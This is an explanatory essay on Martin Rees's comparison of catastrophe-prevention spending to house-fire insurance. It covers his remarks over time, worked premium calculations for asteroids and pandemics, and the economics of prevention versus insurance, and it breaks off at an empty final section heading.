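# Martin Rees's House-Fire Insurance Analogy for Spending on Existential Risk and AI Safety

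## What Rees said about insurance and catastrophe

Martin Rees, a British cosmologist and astrophysicist, argues that societies should pay every year to guard against catastrophes that will probably never happen, much as households buy fire insurance for houses that will probably never burn. He has made this comparison publicly since at least 2014, mostly about pandemics, the misuse of biotechnology and improbable disasters in general. He also lists artificial intelligence (AI) among the dangers, but he did not devise the comparison for it.

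Rees was born in 1942 and became known for his work on quasars, black holes and the formation of galaxies. He was Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025 and president of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010. He has sat in the House of Lords since 2005. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

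By then Rees had written a book about the dangers of the century, which came out in 2003. Rees (2021) recalls in *On the Future* that he called it *Our Final Century?*, but his British publisher deleted the question mark and the American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. He writes that he did not think humanity would wipe itself out, but thought it would need luck to avoid "devastating breakdowns".

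An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A global catastrophe is a disaster that does very great harm worldwide but from which humanity could recover. Rees tends to use "existential" more narrowly. In May 2020, the British campaign group Scientists for Labour published a summary of a conversation with him in which he reserved the word for threats to the survival of the whole species. He allowed that pandemics might eventually qualify if they came at an increasing rate.

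The expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. For example, if a £300,000 house has a 1 in 3,000 chance of burning down this year (invented figures), the expected loss is £100. In ordinary insurance, the premium is the price of cover, but Rees uses the word for yearly public spending that reduces the risk of a catastrophe or prepares people to cope with one.

### The remarks in order

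Rees's insurance comparison grew out of a complaint about which risks people worry about. In CSER's *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (March 2013), he wrote that people in rich countries worry too much about improbable air crashes, possible carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation, and that they should worry more about events that have never happened but could devastate the world if they happened once.

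Rees brought up house insurance the following January in *The overlooked risks that threaten our world*, an interview with the World Economic Forum before its annual meeting in Davos. He listed dangers including extreme climate change, cyberattacks, communications breakdowns and, "more speculatively", lethal viruses that hobbyists might one day make at home. He also asked what could happen if people created AI smarter than themselves. The interviewer suggested that leaders find it hard to attend to risks that have no precedent or seem very unlikely. Rees agreed that it is difficult to persuade anyone to spend money on protection against things that even the greatest pessimists think will probably not happen, and he compared this with the temptation to stop paying house insurance premiums. He was explaining why people neglect such risks and did not yet use the comparison to argue for spending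 more on them.

By March, Rees was using the comparison to give advice. In a short TED talk, *Can we prevent the end of the world?*, he said that a potentially devastating event justifies "a substantial premium to safeguard against it", however improbable, and compared this to buying fire insurance for a home. This is the plainest version of the analogy, and Rees did not tie it to a particular danger. Just before it, he had mentioned nuclear weapons, failing networks, pandemics spread by air travel and panic spread by social media. He then discussed the misuse of biotechnology, and described "dumb robots going rogue" and a network with a mind of its own as "science fiction nightmares" that might become real by 2050.

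Rees used almost the same sentence in *Existential Risks*, a paper for a conference of the Vatican's academies of science and social science, dated 4 May 2014. The talk has "safeguard against", while *Existential Risks* has "safeguard or insure against", which at least suggests that protecting a house and insuring it are separate purchases. The sentence closes a discussion of what a few people could do, by error or by design, with technology that already exists or that Rees confidently expects within 20 years. Most of that discussion is about biotechnology and cyberattack. Machine intelligence appears later in the paper, among mid-century prospects that Rees introduces as tentative.

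Rees then asks whether any threat is "genuinely" existential. The events described so far, he writes, could set civilisation back badly but "wouldn't wipe us all out". So in the one place where he set out the insurance analogy at length, he applied it to global catastrophes. For extinction he used a different argument, from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose one disaster kills 90 percent of humanity and another kills everyone. Some people would call extinction 10 percent worse, because the body count is about that much higher. Others would call it incomparably worse, because it also prevents the existence of every later generation. In the talk Rees sided with the second view and concluded that people should not accept even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. Fire insurance doesn't support that near-zero tolerance, because homeowners pay a moderate sum against a moderate risk and live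 with the risk that remains.

The best-known version dates from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Rees told an online Scientists for Labour meeting on 5 May 2020 that people insure a house against fire, even though it is unlikely to burn, because "you know other houses have burned down", Research Professional News reported. He said people prepare badly for a global event of which "even one occurrence is too many" because they are complacent until it happens. He thought the pandemic had shown that a "big insurance premium" was worth paying. He did not regard COVID-19 as an existential risk, though he said many people thought recurrent pandemics could end up "grinding down our civilisation".

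He returned to the point in the 2021 preface to *On the Future* (first published in 2018), where he hoped nations would see a case for paying "a higher insurance premium" to be better prepared. The main text also proposes a premium against asteroid impact, which he had already put forward in the New Statesman (2014), and describes cuts in carbon emissions as an insurance policy against extreme warming. By the time of the preface, Rees had also joined the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, whose witnesses on 24 February 2021 included the chairman of the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the head of the Association of British Insurers (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021).

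UnHerd recounts that the economist Martin Weitzman also used this analogy. He argued for climate policy as a kind of fire insurance for the planet, reasoning that people insure a house because a fire would be ruinous, not because one is likely.

### Why people neglect the premium

Rees's remarks of January 2014 and May 2020 are in tension over how people treat insurance. In 2014 he described householders as tempted to skip the premium, so politicians were only doing the same thing on a larger scale. In 2020 he described householders as sensibly paying it, which made governments' behaviour odd by comparison.

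Both remarks can be true, since people can feel a temptation and resist it. Rees never connected the two himself, but the most charitable way to do so is probably that low odds make people reluctant to pay for insurance, and seeing other people's houses burn overcomes that reluctance. People have no comparable examples to learn from when a disaster would strike the whole world at once.

They still attribute the neglect to different causes. If the cause is low probability, people should neglect all unlikely dangers, even those with many precedents, whereas if it is a lack of precedents, a single example should greatly reduce the neglect.

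Howard Kunreuther, a Wharton School economist who specialised in unlikely disasters, partly supports both accounts but also complicates them. Speaking to the podcaster David Wright in *Howard Kunreuther on Behavioral Economics of Risk*, he described people who decide that a probability is too small to bother with and so never consider the consequences, which matches Rees's 2014 account. He said people who have lived through a disaster do the reverse, thinking about the consequences and forgetting the likelihood. But he meant a disaster they had experienced themselves, and five or ten years after a hurricane, even they may no longer keep it in mind. People also copy their neighbours, who mostly ignore the risk too.

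Kunreuther also mentioned in passing that homeowners are often required to have insurance. This matters for the 2020 remark because, if many households insure against fire because someone requires it, their having insurance is weaker evidence that knowing about other fires makes people prudent. Governments would then lack both a vivid example and a requirement to insure, since there is rarely anyone who can impose one on them.

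The COVID-19 pandemic does not fit well with the idea that people prepare once they know of other fires, because there had been pandemics before. Rees told Scientists for Labour that a large outbreak should be expected every ten to twenty years, and that scientists had long warned of one. In the preface, he writes that some countries in the Far East had been through SARS, an earlier coronavirus, in the 2000s, and had better plans when COVID-19 arrived. Britain and the United States had escaped SARS. The British government had a detailed plan, but it was for influenza, which caused the 1918 pandemic.

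If that account is right, countries prepared for the kind of disaster they had suffered themselves. Knowing about disasters elsewhere, as Britain knew about SARS, did little to prompt them. This looks more like Kunreuther's householder, who needs a disaster of his own, than the one Rees described in 2020. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only a few countries, which differ in many other ways. Still, it suggests a worse outlook for a danger that would be unrecoverable the first time, because the experience that prompts people to prepare would come too late.

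Rees was more hopeful in May 2020, when he said that people had learned they need to prepare. Kunreuther's point about forgetting is a reason for doubt, and someone in the audience also worried about short political memories. In reply, Rees cited a bill from Lord John Bird that would force Members of Parliament to consider how new laws affect future generations. Rees also worries in his preface that governments would plan only for new coronaviruses, and so prepare for "the battle just past".

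Rees's explanation is political as well as psychological. He writes in the preface that politicians have an incentive to prepare for local floods and terrorist attacks, which may well happen before the next election, but less incentive to prepare for something unfamiliar and global. A minister could see the danger clearly and still decline to pay for protection. The analogy fits such a minister poorly because a householder expects to be living in the house when it burns, while the minister may have left office before a catastrophe happens.

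### What the advice to pay leaves open

Rees uses the analogy both to explain why people neglect unprecedented dangers and to recommend spending money on them. The explanation does little to support the recommendation. The habits that lead people to dismiss a serious but unfamiliar threat also lead them to dismiss a silly one, so a danger's lack of funding is not evidence that it deserves any. Rees seems aware of this. In the World Economic Forum interview, he gave CSER the task of separating the risks worth thinking about from those that can safely be left to science fiction, which has to be done before anyone can set a sensible premium.

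Rees is also imprecise about what the money buys. In 2020 he described the premium as paying for the ability "to cope better" with a disaster, which suggests spare hospital beds and stocks of protective clothing. In the TED talk it paid for safeguards. In the preface he calls it a false economy not to act to "minimise" the probability of catastrophes, which is prevention, but then justifies the premium as a way to be better prepared. Protection may also require more than money. In the Vatican paper, right after the fire-insurance passage, he warns that no society can be fully secure against biological error or terror, and that some of the remaining risk could be removed only by measures as unpalatable as universal surveillance.

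For pandemics, Rees gives a rough sum to spend but doesn't calculate the premium. In his preface, he mentions estimates that COVID-19's financial cost over five years exceeded $20 trillion, excluding deaths and long illness. He asks whether it does not seem prudent, "in retrospect", to spend several hundred billion dollars worldwide on preparing for such risks and mitigating them. That is a few percent of the loss, but the comparison assumes that the pandemic happens. A finance ministry drawing up a budget in 2015 would have had to multiply the $20 trillion by the chance of such a pandemic and estimate how much of the damage the spending would prevent.

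## How the premium is calculated

Rees (2014) calculated the premium for asteroid risk "in the usual way, by multiplying probability by consequences", in *The world in 2050 and beyond*, a lecture he gave at Harvard that November. On that basis, he said, it is worth spending a billion dollars a year to reduce the risk.

This makes Rees's premium a fair premium, one that equals the expected loss and adds nothing for an insurer's costs or profit. Asteroids suit this method better than most dangers because astronomers can count them and estimate how often each size hits the Earth. The yearly risk from asteroids isn't growing, which is one reason Rees worries about them much less than about engineered viruses.

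### The billion-dollar asteroid

Rees didn't explain his calculation in the lecture, but he estimated that a body a few kilometres across hits Earth about once every ten million years. If such an impact killed a billion people, the average over that period would be 100 deaths a year. Spending $1 billion a year to prevent them all would cost $10 million per life saved.

Governments use a figure of this kind, the value of a statistical life, to decide how much to spend to prevent one expected death. *The Right Price for Defending Against Existential Risk of Asteroids* (Walsh, 2017) mentions American estimates upwards of $9.1 million. This reconstruction in effect applies a rich country's figure to the whole world.

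Mark Boslough of the University of New Mexico, who studies asteroid defense, asked Rees about the estimate. Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, reports the assumptions from their 2015 email exchange: an impact every few million years that kills a billion people, a value of several million dollars per life, and a recovery that costs ten years of world GDP, at about $100 trillion a year. If "several" means three and "few" means four, the lives come to $3 quadrillion and the recovery to $1 quadrillion. Spread over four million years, the $4 quadrillion total is $1 billion a year, the same answer from a different calculation.

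Boslough calls this a ballpark figure and objects mainly to the dollar value placed on a life. He argues that policymakers don't pay millions of dollars to save one. In the early 1990s, antibiotics costing 25 cents per treatment could have prevented most of the 3.6 million deaths a year from pneumonia, but nobody provided the money. In 2014, European rescues of migrants in the Mediterranean saved lives at roughly $1,000 each. At that price, 100 expected deaths a year would justify spending $100,000 a year on asteroids, leaving aside the economic damage.

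The amount governments pay to save a life is not a measure of its worth, and one could equally conclude from Boslough's examples that the world spends far too little on pneumonia. The examples still matter for setting priorities, because if a billion dollars would save many more people from pneumonia than from asteroids, a large expected loss from asteroids is no reason to deal with them first. Boslough himself prefers to measure the risk in expected deaths rather than money.

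The premium depends as much on how often impacts occur as on the value placed on each life. Walsh applies the same rule with a value of $2 million per life, taken from the American judge Richard Posner. For the frequency, Walsh uses a British task force's estimate that an asteroid able to kill 1.5 billion people has a 1 in 250,000 chance of hitting in any year. The expected loss is then $12 billion a year, twelve times Rees's figure, even though Walsh's value per life is a fifth of Rees's.

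In 2022 Rees gave a lower figure of £100 million to £200 million. His earlier figure of a billion dollars was worth a little over £600 million in late 2014, so his estimate had fallen by a factor of roughly three to six. He does not seem to have explained the change.

Completed asteroid surveys don't explain the reduction, because most of the large asteroids had been found before Rees proposed the billion. The surveys were therefore already a good reason to lower a premium based on the long-run rate of impacts. In 1998 the US Congress set a goal of finding 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. GiveWell (2013), a charity evaluator, reports that astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981 by September 2011. Rees knew about this progress, since he wrote in the Vatican paper of May 2014 that people could already be forewarned of impacts by bodies of that size.

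It is also unclear how far the surveys should lower the premium. Boslough says they cut the expected toll from asteroids of all sizes about tenfold, to roughly 100 deaths a year. At $10 million a life, the premium is again $1 billion. The match is a coincidence, because Rees was describing rare impacts by large bodies, while much of the remaining toll comes from smaller ones. But it shows that different assumptions can easily produce the same premium.

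### What a programme is worth

Even if people agree on the inputs, the rule needs a correction, because a sensible budget depends on how much of the danger the money would remove, not just on the expected loss.

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe in a given year and L the loss if it happens. Without a prevention programme, the expected loss is pL. A programme that lowers the probability by Δp leaves an expected loss of (p − Δp)L, so its benefit is the difference:

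pL − (p − Δp)L = ΔpL

The programme is worth buying if ΔpL is greater than its cost. Since Δp can't be larger than p, the programme is worth at most the expected loss, pL, to someone who is not risk-averse, and it is worth that much only if it removes the whole risk. If the expected loss from asteroids is $1 billion a year, a programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth $100 million a year. If nothing can be done about a danger, the right amount to spend on prevention is zero, however large the expected loss.

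This ceiling can be mistaken for a target. Prospect's *Rocks in space* (2001) calculates Britain's share of the asteroid risk from a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an impact, ten million British deaths and £1 million per life. The expected loss is £100 million a year, which the essay calls the minimum Britain should spend. But it also says it is hard to imagine how to spend so much, and supports a programme costing about £10 million. The smaller sum is easier to defend, since £10 million a year is worth paying if it removes more than a tenth of the risk. If Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid* reports him correctly, Posner made a similar mistake with a formula that sets spending on prevention equal to the cost of the disaster times its probability.

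An asteroid survey is a good test of the corrected rule because finding an asteroid does not change its orbit. The survey saves lives only if an asteroid is on course to hit Earth and people can then deflect it or prepare for the impact. In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) accounts for this by assuming that early detection gives a 1 in 20 chance of averting the deaths. He puts the chance of an impact by a body between one and ten kilometres wide at 1 in 5,000 per century, and the average death toll at 1.9 billion. The surveys had cost about $600 million, so they saved an expected 19,000 lives at about $31,600 each.

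Newberry says the 1 in 20 is a placeholder, but it greatly affects the result. He estimates that finishing the search would cost $1.2 billion and save lives at about $75,000 each, now that the chance of such an impact has fallen to 1 in 120,000 per century. In that estimate he leaves out the 1 in 20 and treats all the remaining risk as removable. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life, which is still below the American value of a statistical life but much less of a bargain.

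The same method fills the gap in Rees's sum for pandemics, which took the $20 trillion cost of COVID-19 as given. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman, an adviser to the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and the Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley do the calculation for the United States. They take an estimate that the pandemic cost the country $16 trillion and assume that one as bad comes about once a century, a 1 percent chance each year. Cutting that chance by 0.2 percentage points is worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year. They think their proposed pandemic measures would cost less than that and achieve at least as large a cut.

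### One part in a thousand

Rees makes a similar argument for his own field. He told the journalist Richard Sergay that at most a few dozen people were thinking about extreme risks, and that they would have "more than earned" their keep if they reduced the probability of such a disaster by one part in a thousand. He said much the same about CSER to the physicist Sean Carroll.

Rees's figure of "one part in a thousand" has the right form, since it refers to a change in probability, but it can mean two things. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 percent risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. If Rees means a thousandth of the existing risk, the probability falls from 1 percent to 0.999 percent, which saves 80,000 expected lives. If he means 0.1 percentage points, it falls to 0.9 percent, which saves 8 million expected lives.

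The first reading is more natural and is enough for his argument. At $10 million a life, 80,000 lives are worth $800 billion. Even at Boslough's $1,000 a life, they are worth $80 million, which would pay a few dozen academics for years. In the Harvard lecture, Rees set an even lower threshold, a reduction of "one in the sixth decimal place". If that means one in a million, it would save an expected 8,000 lives in this example.

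The claim depends on the danger being large to begin with, since a thousandth of a billion-dollar asteroid premium is only $1 million a year. It also depends on the researchers achieving the reduction, and nobody could observe a fall from 1 percent to 0.999 percent. A research centre could also raise the risk slightly, for example by drawing attention to a dangerous technique. Rees's arithmetic shows that a small reduction would be worth a lot, but he would need other evidence that the centre is likely to achieve one.

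### Discounting losses that are decades away

Some dangers could strike this year, while others, such as extreme warming, would mostly harm people who are now children or not yet born. The premium for these later dangers depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a cost or benefit counts for each year it is delayed.

Rees disagrees about this with Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish campaigner whose Copenhagen Consensus project ranks climate policy below more immediate help for the world's poor. In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, Rees (2019) says that Lomborg accepts the science but applies a standard discount rate, which in effect "writes off what happens beyond 2050". Rees sides with the economists Weitzman and Nicholas Stern, who think it worth paying a premium now to protect people in the next century from the worst outcomes. In *Crunch Time for the Human Race*, an interview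 with Powell, he put Lomborg's rate at 5 percent and compared it to the rate someone might use to decide whether to build offices.

At an annual discount rate of 5 percent, preventing $1 trillion of damage 75 years from now is worth about $26 billion today. At 1 percent, it is worth about $470 billion. Two people who agree on every scientific fact can therefore disagree about 18-fold on the premium if they use these different rates.

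For Rees, the choice of discount rate is above all an ethical question of whether to "discriminate on grounds of date of birth". He points out that rules on radioactive waste already use a rate of practically zero, since they require stores not to leak for at least 10,000 years. He has a strong objection to caring less about people just because they will live later. But economists also discount because money invested now can grow, and because later generations may be richer and better able to protect themselves. Someone could value every generation equally and still accept those reasons.

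Rees replied to the second group of reasons in another interview, where he imagined that astronomers had found an asteroid with a 10 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2100, then 83 years away. He doubted that people would leave the problem to richer successors with better technology and thought they should treat climate change the same way.

The asteroid example is of limited help against Lomborg, because he could keep his discount rate and still agree to start work at once. The assumptions Rees gave Boslough imply a loss of $4 quadrillion. A 10 percent chance of that is an expected loss of $400 trillion, which is still about $7 trillion after 83 years of discounting at 5 percent. The example shows that a big enough loss can remain large after heavy discounting, but Rees and Lomborg disagree partly about whether climate change is such a loss.

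### Whether extinction is a much larger loss

The other value choice is how much larger L should be for extinction than for the death of 90 percent of people, a comparison Parfit made. If only the deaths count, the premium against extinction should be about 11 percent higher than the premium against the death of 90 percent. Rees, an astronomer, thinks extinction is much worse because, as he told Carroll, the Sun has 6 billion years left and humans are unlikely to be the culmination of evolution. He added that if humans are the only intelligent species in the galaxy, their fate matters well beyond the Earth.

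Counting future people changes the calculation more than any plausible disagreement about the frequency of asteroid impacts. Newberry estimates that if humanity stays on Earth, there could be around 100 trillion lives to come. Extinction would then be about 14,000 times as bad as the death of 90 percent of people, assuming the survivors recover. If humanity spreads through the solar system, he estimates 10²⁷ future lives. With that many, each $1 spent on the asteroid surveys saved about 500 million expected lives.

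Posner was far more restrained when he priced extinction to judge whether a particle accelerator was worth its tiny risk of destroying the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he valued each life at $50,000, or $300 trillion for everyone alive, then doubled the total as a "crude adjustment" for future lives, though he had no particular reason to stop at double. Walsh's asteroid calculation uses $2 million per life, a figure taken from Posner, which would have made the total 40 times as large.

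Others conclude that multiplication no longer works here. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats permanent ruin as an infinite harm, so that any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. But an infinite L makes ΔpL infinite for every programme that reduces the risk at all. A telescope that removes a billionth of the risk would be worth as much as one that removes half of it, so the calculation doesn't help set a budget. Rees doesn't go this far. He warned in the Harvard lecture that refusing every dangerous experiment has a "hidden cost", because one of them might lead to a new source of energy.

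### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't have to settle how much future people matter before they spend much more. They think arguments that rest on the value of all future lives would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters wouldn't accept this. So they count only American lives and use the methods that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

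"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, considers a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people and assumes that the package cuts the chance of one during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. In a US population of 330 million, this would save about 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting for the full ten years at 7 percent reduces that to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

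This calculation uses a higher discount rate than the one Rees criticises and gives extinction no special weight. About 80 percent of the benefit, measured in years of life, would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is a cut of 0.5 percentage points. With that cut, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

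The package combines many measures, so a good average could hide some that aren't worth their cost. Martin (2015) adds that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. That is probably a minor problem at $40 billion a year, a small part of the American economy, but it would matter more if governments tried to pay for protection against everything on Rees's list.

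The more serious doubt is about Δp. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine many worlds like this one, varied to reflect what people don't know, and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but they don't derive it from evidence about each measure. On their cautious figures, the package is worth less than $400 billion if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.06 points. They put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85 percent, so the package has to remove at least a thirtieth of it to be worth that much. Removing a thousandth of the risk, which Rees thought would be enough to justify a few dozen researchers, would be worth only about $12 billion.

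## How preventing a catastrophe differs from insuring a house

Rees's fair premium leaves out risk aversion, the main reason people insure their houses. Insurers have to cover their costs, so householders usually pay more than their expected loss. Risk-averse householders willingly pay the extra to be rid of the risk.

### Why householders pay extra

People are risk-averse about money because an extra dollar matters less to them the more they have. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, which assumes that losing a tenth of their wealth is equally bad for rich and poor people.

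Suppose an owner has $500,000 in all, including a $400,000 house with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. The fair premium is $400. With full cover at a premium m, the owner ends the year with $500,000 − m whether or not there is a fire. Without cover, the owner has a 0.999 chance of ending with $500,000 and a 0.001 chance of ending with $100,000. The most the owner would pay is the m that makes these equally good:

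ln(500,000 − m) = 0.999 ln(500,000) + 0.001 ln(100,000)

This gives about $804, roughly twice the fair premium. The insurer can therefore charge more than $400 and still leave the owner better off.

Not everyone would buy house insurance. Bingham (2012), in *Risk for Actuaries and Risk for Everyone*, describes a property developer who never insures his buildings, because if one burned down he would rebuild it or sell the plot. One house is a small part of the developer's wealth, as it is of an insurance company's, so both can treat the loss as just money, but for most owners it would be a disaster.

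Rees calculated his asteroid premium as the developer would, by multiplying probability by consequences. Risk aversion makes people value insurance more, but it doesn't always make them value prevention more. So the fact that humanity has only one planet doesn't necessarily mean he should have added something for risk aversion, as a householder does.

### Insurance against prevention

Fire insurance pays out after a fire and does nothing to make one less likely. Deflecting an asteroid is prevention, and so is AI safety research that makes a disaster less likely. The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker set out this distinction in 1972, calling prevention "self-protection". They used a third term, "self-insurance", for reducing the size of a loss rather than its probability.

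Insurance takes a little money from owners whose houses are standing and gives a lot to those whose houses have burned. Ehrlich and Becker, quoted in *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024), wrote that prevention is different: "Unlike insurance, self-protection does not redistribute income." An owner who spends $1,000 on rewiring and loses the house anyway is $1,000 poorer when they most need the money.

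Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (1984, published 1985) that people who are more risk-averse want more self-insurance but don't necessarily want more prevention.

Peter illustrates the puzzle with someone who has $200 and a 65 percent chance of losing $100. Spending $30 on prevention would cut that chance to 35 percent. The expected loss would fall from $65 to $35, so on average the spending would pay for itself. But the worst outcome would leave the person with $70 instead of $100. Someone with logarithmic utility would turn this down, yet would pay $65 for full insurance.

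Prevention is unattractive here because the starting probability is high. For the owner of the $400,000 house, a measure that cuts the yearly chance of fire by 0.05 percentage points reduces the expected loss by $200 whatever the starting chance. If the chance starts at 0.1 percent, the owner would pay about $401 for the measure. At 25 percent the owner would pay about $200, so risk aversion adds almost nothing, and at 90 percent only $87. The amount falls because the more likely a fire is, the more likely the owner is to bear the cost of the measure with only $100,000 left rather than out of $500,000.

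Peter reports a general version of this result, which Bruno Jullien, Bernard Salanié and François Salanié published in 1999. A more risk-averse person spends more on prevention than a less risk-averse one only if the less risk-averse person's chosen spending leaves the chance of loss below some threshold. The threshold depends on both people's preferences, and Peter notes that the result is hard to test empirically. In the simpler case where prevention removes the risk completely, the owner would pay the same $804 as for full insurance, because both guarantee the same wealth.

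The catastrophes Rees discusses are mostly unlikely in any given year, so risk aversion probably strengthens his case for preventing them. The case is weaker for someone who thinks a catastrophe is very likely and that the available measures would reduce the chance only slightly. That person could still support the measures for their expected benefit, but couldn't assume that risk aversion justifies paying extra. Doubts about whether prevention works, which are serious in a young field like AI safety, make the effect of risk aversion even harder to predict.

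The insurance analogy fits better when Rees talks about coping with a pandemic. Spare hospital beds and stocks of protective clothing are self-insurance, because they reduce the harm a pandemic does without making one less likely. Like an insurance policy, they cost money in ordinary years and are most useful in the worst ones.

### Losses that money cannot make good

A global catastrophe short of extinction would leave survivors to help, but an insurance policy against extinction would be worthless because there would be nobody left to compensate.

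In *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, Cook and Graham (1977) studied things that money can't replace, such as good health or the life of a child. They found that even a risk-averse person offered a fair premium will typically not insure such things fully. Parents have little financial reason to insure the life of a child who earns nothing, but they will pay a great deal to keep the child safe. In their model, the amount of insurance people would buy on something irreplaceable usually understates what protecting it is worth to them. Low demand for insurance against extinction would therefore not be an argument against spending to prevent it.

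Death also changes how risk aversion affects prevention. An owner whose house burns down despite rewiring misses the money spent on it, but someone who dies doesn't miss what they spent on prevention. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, found that risk aversion makes people willing to pay more to eliminate a risk of dying if they don't care how much money is left after their death. If they want to leave money to their heirs, risk aversion can raise or lower what they would pay for a partial reduction in the risk.

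Extinction leaves no heirs, so the first result seems more relevant. It is still only a rough guide to public spending, because Eeckhoudt and Hammitt modelled one person's choices about money and death. The result also depends on holding the monetary value of life fixed when comparing people with different attitudes to risk. Without that assumption, risk aversion can reduce what people would pay.

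### Whether a single gamble can be insured

Insurers can take on risks that would ruin their customers because they pool many largely independent risks, which makes the total loss predictable. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, gives the example of 100 sites, each with a 5 percent chance of being hit by a hurricane in the next year. The insurer charges each customer 10 percent of the possible loss, so it collects enough to pay ten claims and expects to pay five.

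If an insurer covers 100 independent sites, each with a 5 percent chance of a claim, and collects enough to pay ten claims, there is only about a 1 percent chance that it will fall short. If a single hurricane would instead hit either all the sites or none, the insurer still expects five claims on average, but there is a 5 percent chance that it will owe 100 and have enough for only ten. A global catastrophe is like the hurricane, except that the insurer would be among the victims.

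One objection to Rees is that humanity can't reason like an insurance customer. An insurance company with millions of policies can predict its total losses with near certainty, whereas humanity faces a single gamble, with no other planets over which to average the result. On this view, paying for protection that will almost certainly prove unnecessary is a poor bet.

But the customer faces a single gamble too. A healthy 30-year-old may sensibly buy cheap life insurance to protect a family, even with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying that year. Pooling lets the company afford to sell the policy, but it isn't why the customer wants it, and Rees is comparing humanity to the customer.

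A better version of the objection is that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many, but the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. If so, the reason for paying $804 instead of $400 doesn't carry over to saving lives. This is a fair point against adding a margin for risk aversion to the part of the premium based on deaths, but it doesn't change the fair premium itself. If every life counts equally, a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million people is worth as much as saving 1,000 people for certain. Someone who prefers the certain rescue needs a separate argument for that preference.

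Prevention can be worth more when people cannot pool their risk, even when the loss is financial. Cook and Graham give an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. A town without fire insurance has one fire a year, costing $10,000, and pays $12,000 a year to rent a fire engine that prevents it. That can make sense if the whole loss would otherwise fall on one unlucky household. If the townspeople could insure each other, the engine would be worth only $10,000. Nobody outside the world can insure it against a global catastrophe, so people can only prevent one, prepare for it or bear the loss.

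### Who pays for protection that everyone shares

House insurance pays only the householder who bought it, but a country that pays to deflect an asteroid protects every country that would have suffered, including those that refused to contribute. Each country is therefore tempted to let others pay, which economists call the free-rider problem.

Suppose ten countries could each gain $200 million from a prevention programme that costs $1 billion in total. Together they would gain $2 billion, so the programme is worth buying. A country that paid for it alone would lose $800 million. If all ten split the cost equally, each would come out $100 million ahead, but any one of them would come out $200 million ahead if the other nine paid. The programme might therefore never happen, even if every government understood the danger and agreed on the figures.

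This gives governments a reason to underspend that is separate from the psychological habits Rees describes. A householder who skips the premium risks their own house, but a government that skips its share may be shrewdly counting on other governments to pay. Persuading it that the danger is real won't be enough. It may also need an agreement that makes its contribution depend on everyone else's.

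The problem is less severe when one country has enough at stake to justify paying for prevention alone. Shulman and Thornley counted only American lives and still found that their package was worth its cost to the United States. But a government that reasons this way will stop spending once the next dollar brings its own citizens less than a dollar of benefit, even if that dollar would benefit the rest of the world much more.

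### A fire extinguisher

Preventing a catastrophe is more like buying a fire extinguisher than buying fire insurance. Broome (2013), an Oxford philosopher, uses the extinguisher comparison in *A Small Chance of Disaster* to discuss climate change. He argues that a house fire, though unlikely, would be so bad that it may justify the cost of an extinguisher. The owner also has to consider how many fires the extinguisher would put out, because its value depends more on how much it reduces the expected loss (ΔpL) than on the expected loss itself (pL).

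An extinguisher can stop a small fire from destroying the house, though it doesn't stop fires from starting. It is useful without a payout, a pool of other customers or anyone to compensate afterwards. Its usefulness also doesn't depend on risk aversion. Broome thinks people should choose whatever has the greatest expected value, so Dionne and Eeckhoudt's result doesn't undermine his argument.

The extinguisher comparison keeps Rees's main point, that an unlikely event can deserve more attention than a likely one. Broome complains that climate scientists concentrate on the most probable amount of warming, when the small chance of extreme warming may matter more. The comparison also makes it easier to see that prevention may fail, since nobody guarantees that an extinguisher will work, whereas an insurer owes the owner money if there is a fire.

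Broome doesn't assume that the worst case always matters most. He supposes a 1 in 100 chance that climate change kills billions of people, which gives tens of millions of expected deaths. According to World Health Organization reports he cites, the likely warming will kill about that many anyway. He argues that if the catastrophe dominates the decision, it will be because of the people who would never be born. Rees counts their absence as an enormous loss, but many people think that adding people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. Broome says this view needs to be reconciled with the belief that extinction would be terrible, and he leaves the question open.

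The extinguisher is an imperfect analogy because it mainly protects its buyer. Zeckhauser's fire engine is closer in this respect, since the whole town benefits and someone has to persuade the residents to share the cost of renting it.

### How insurers treat losses that arrive together

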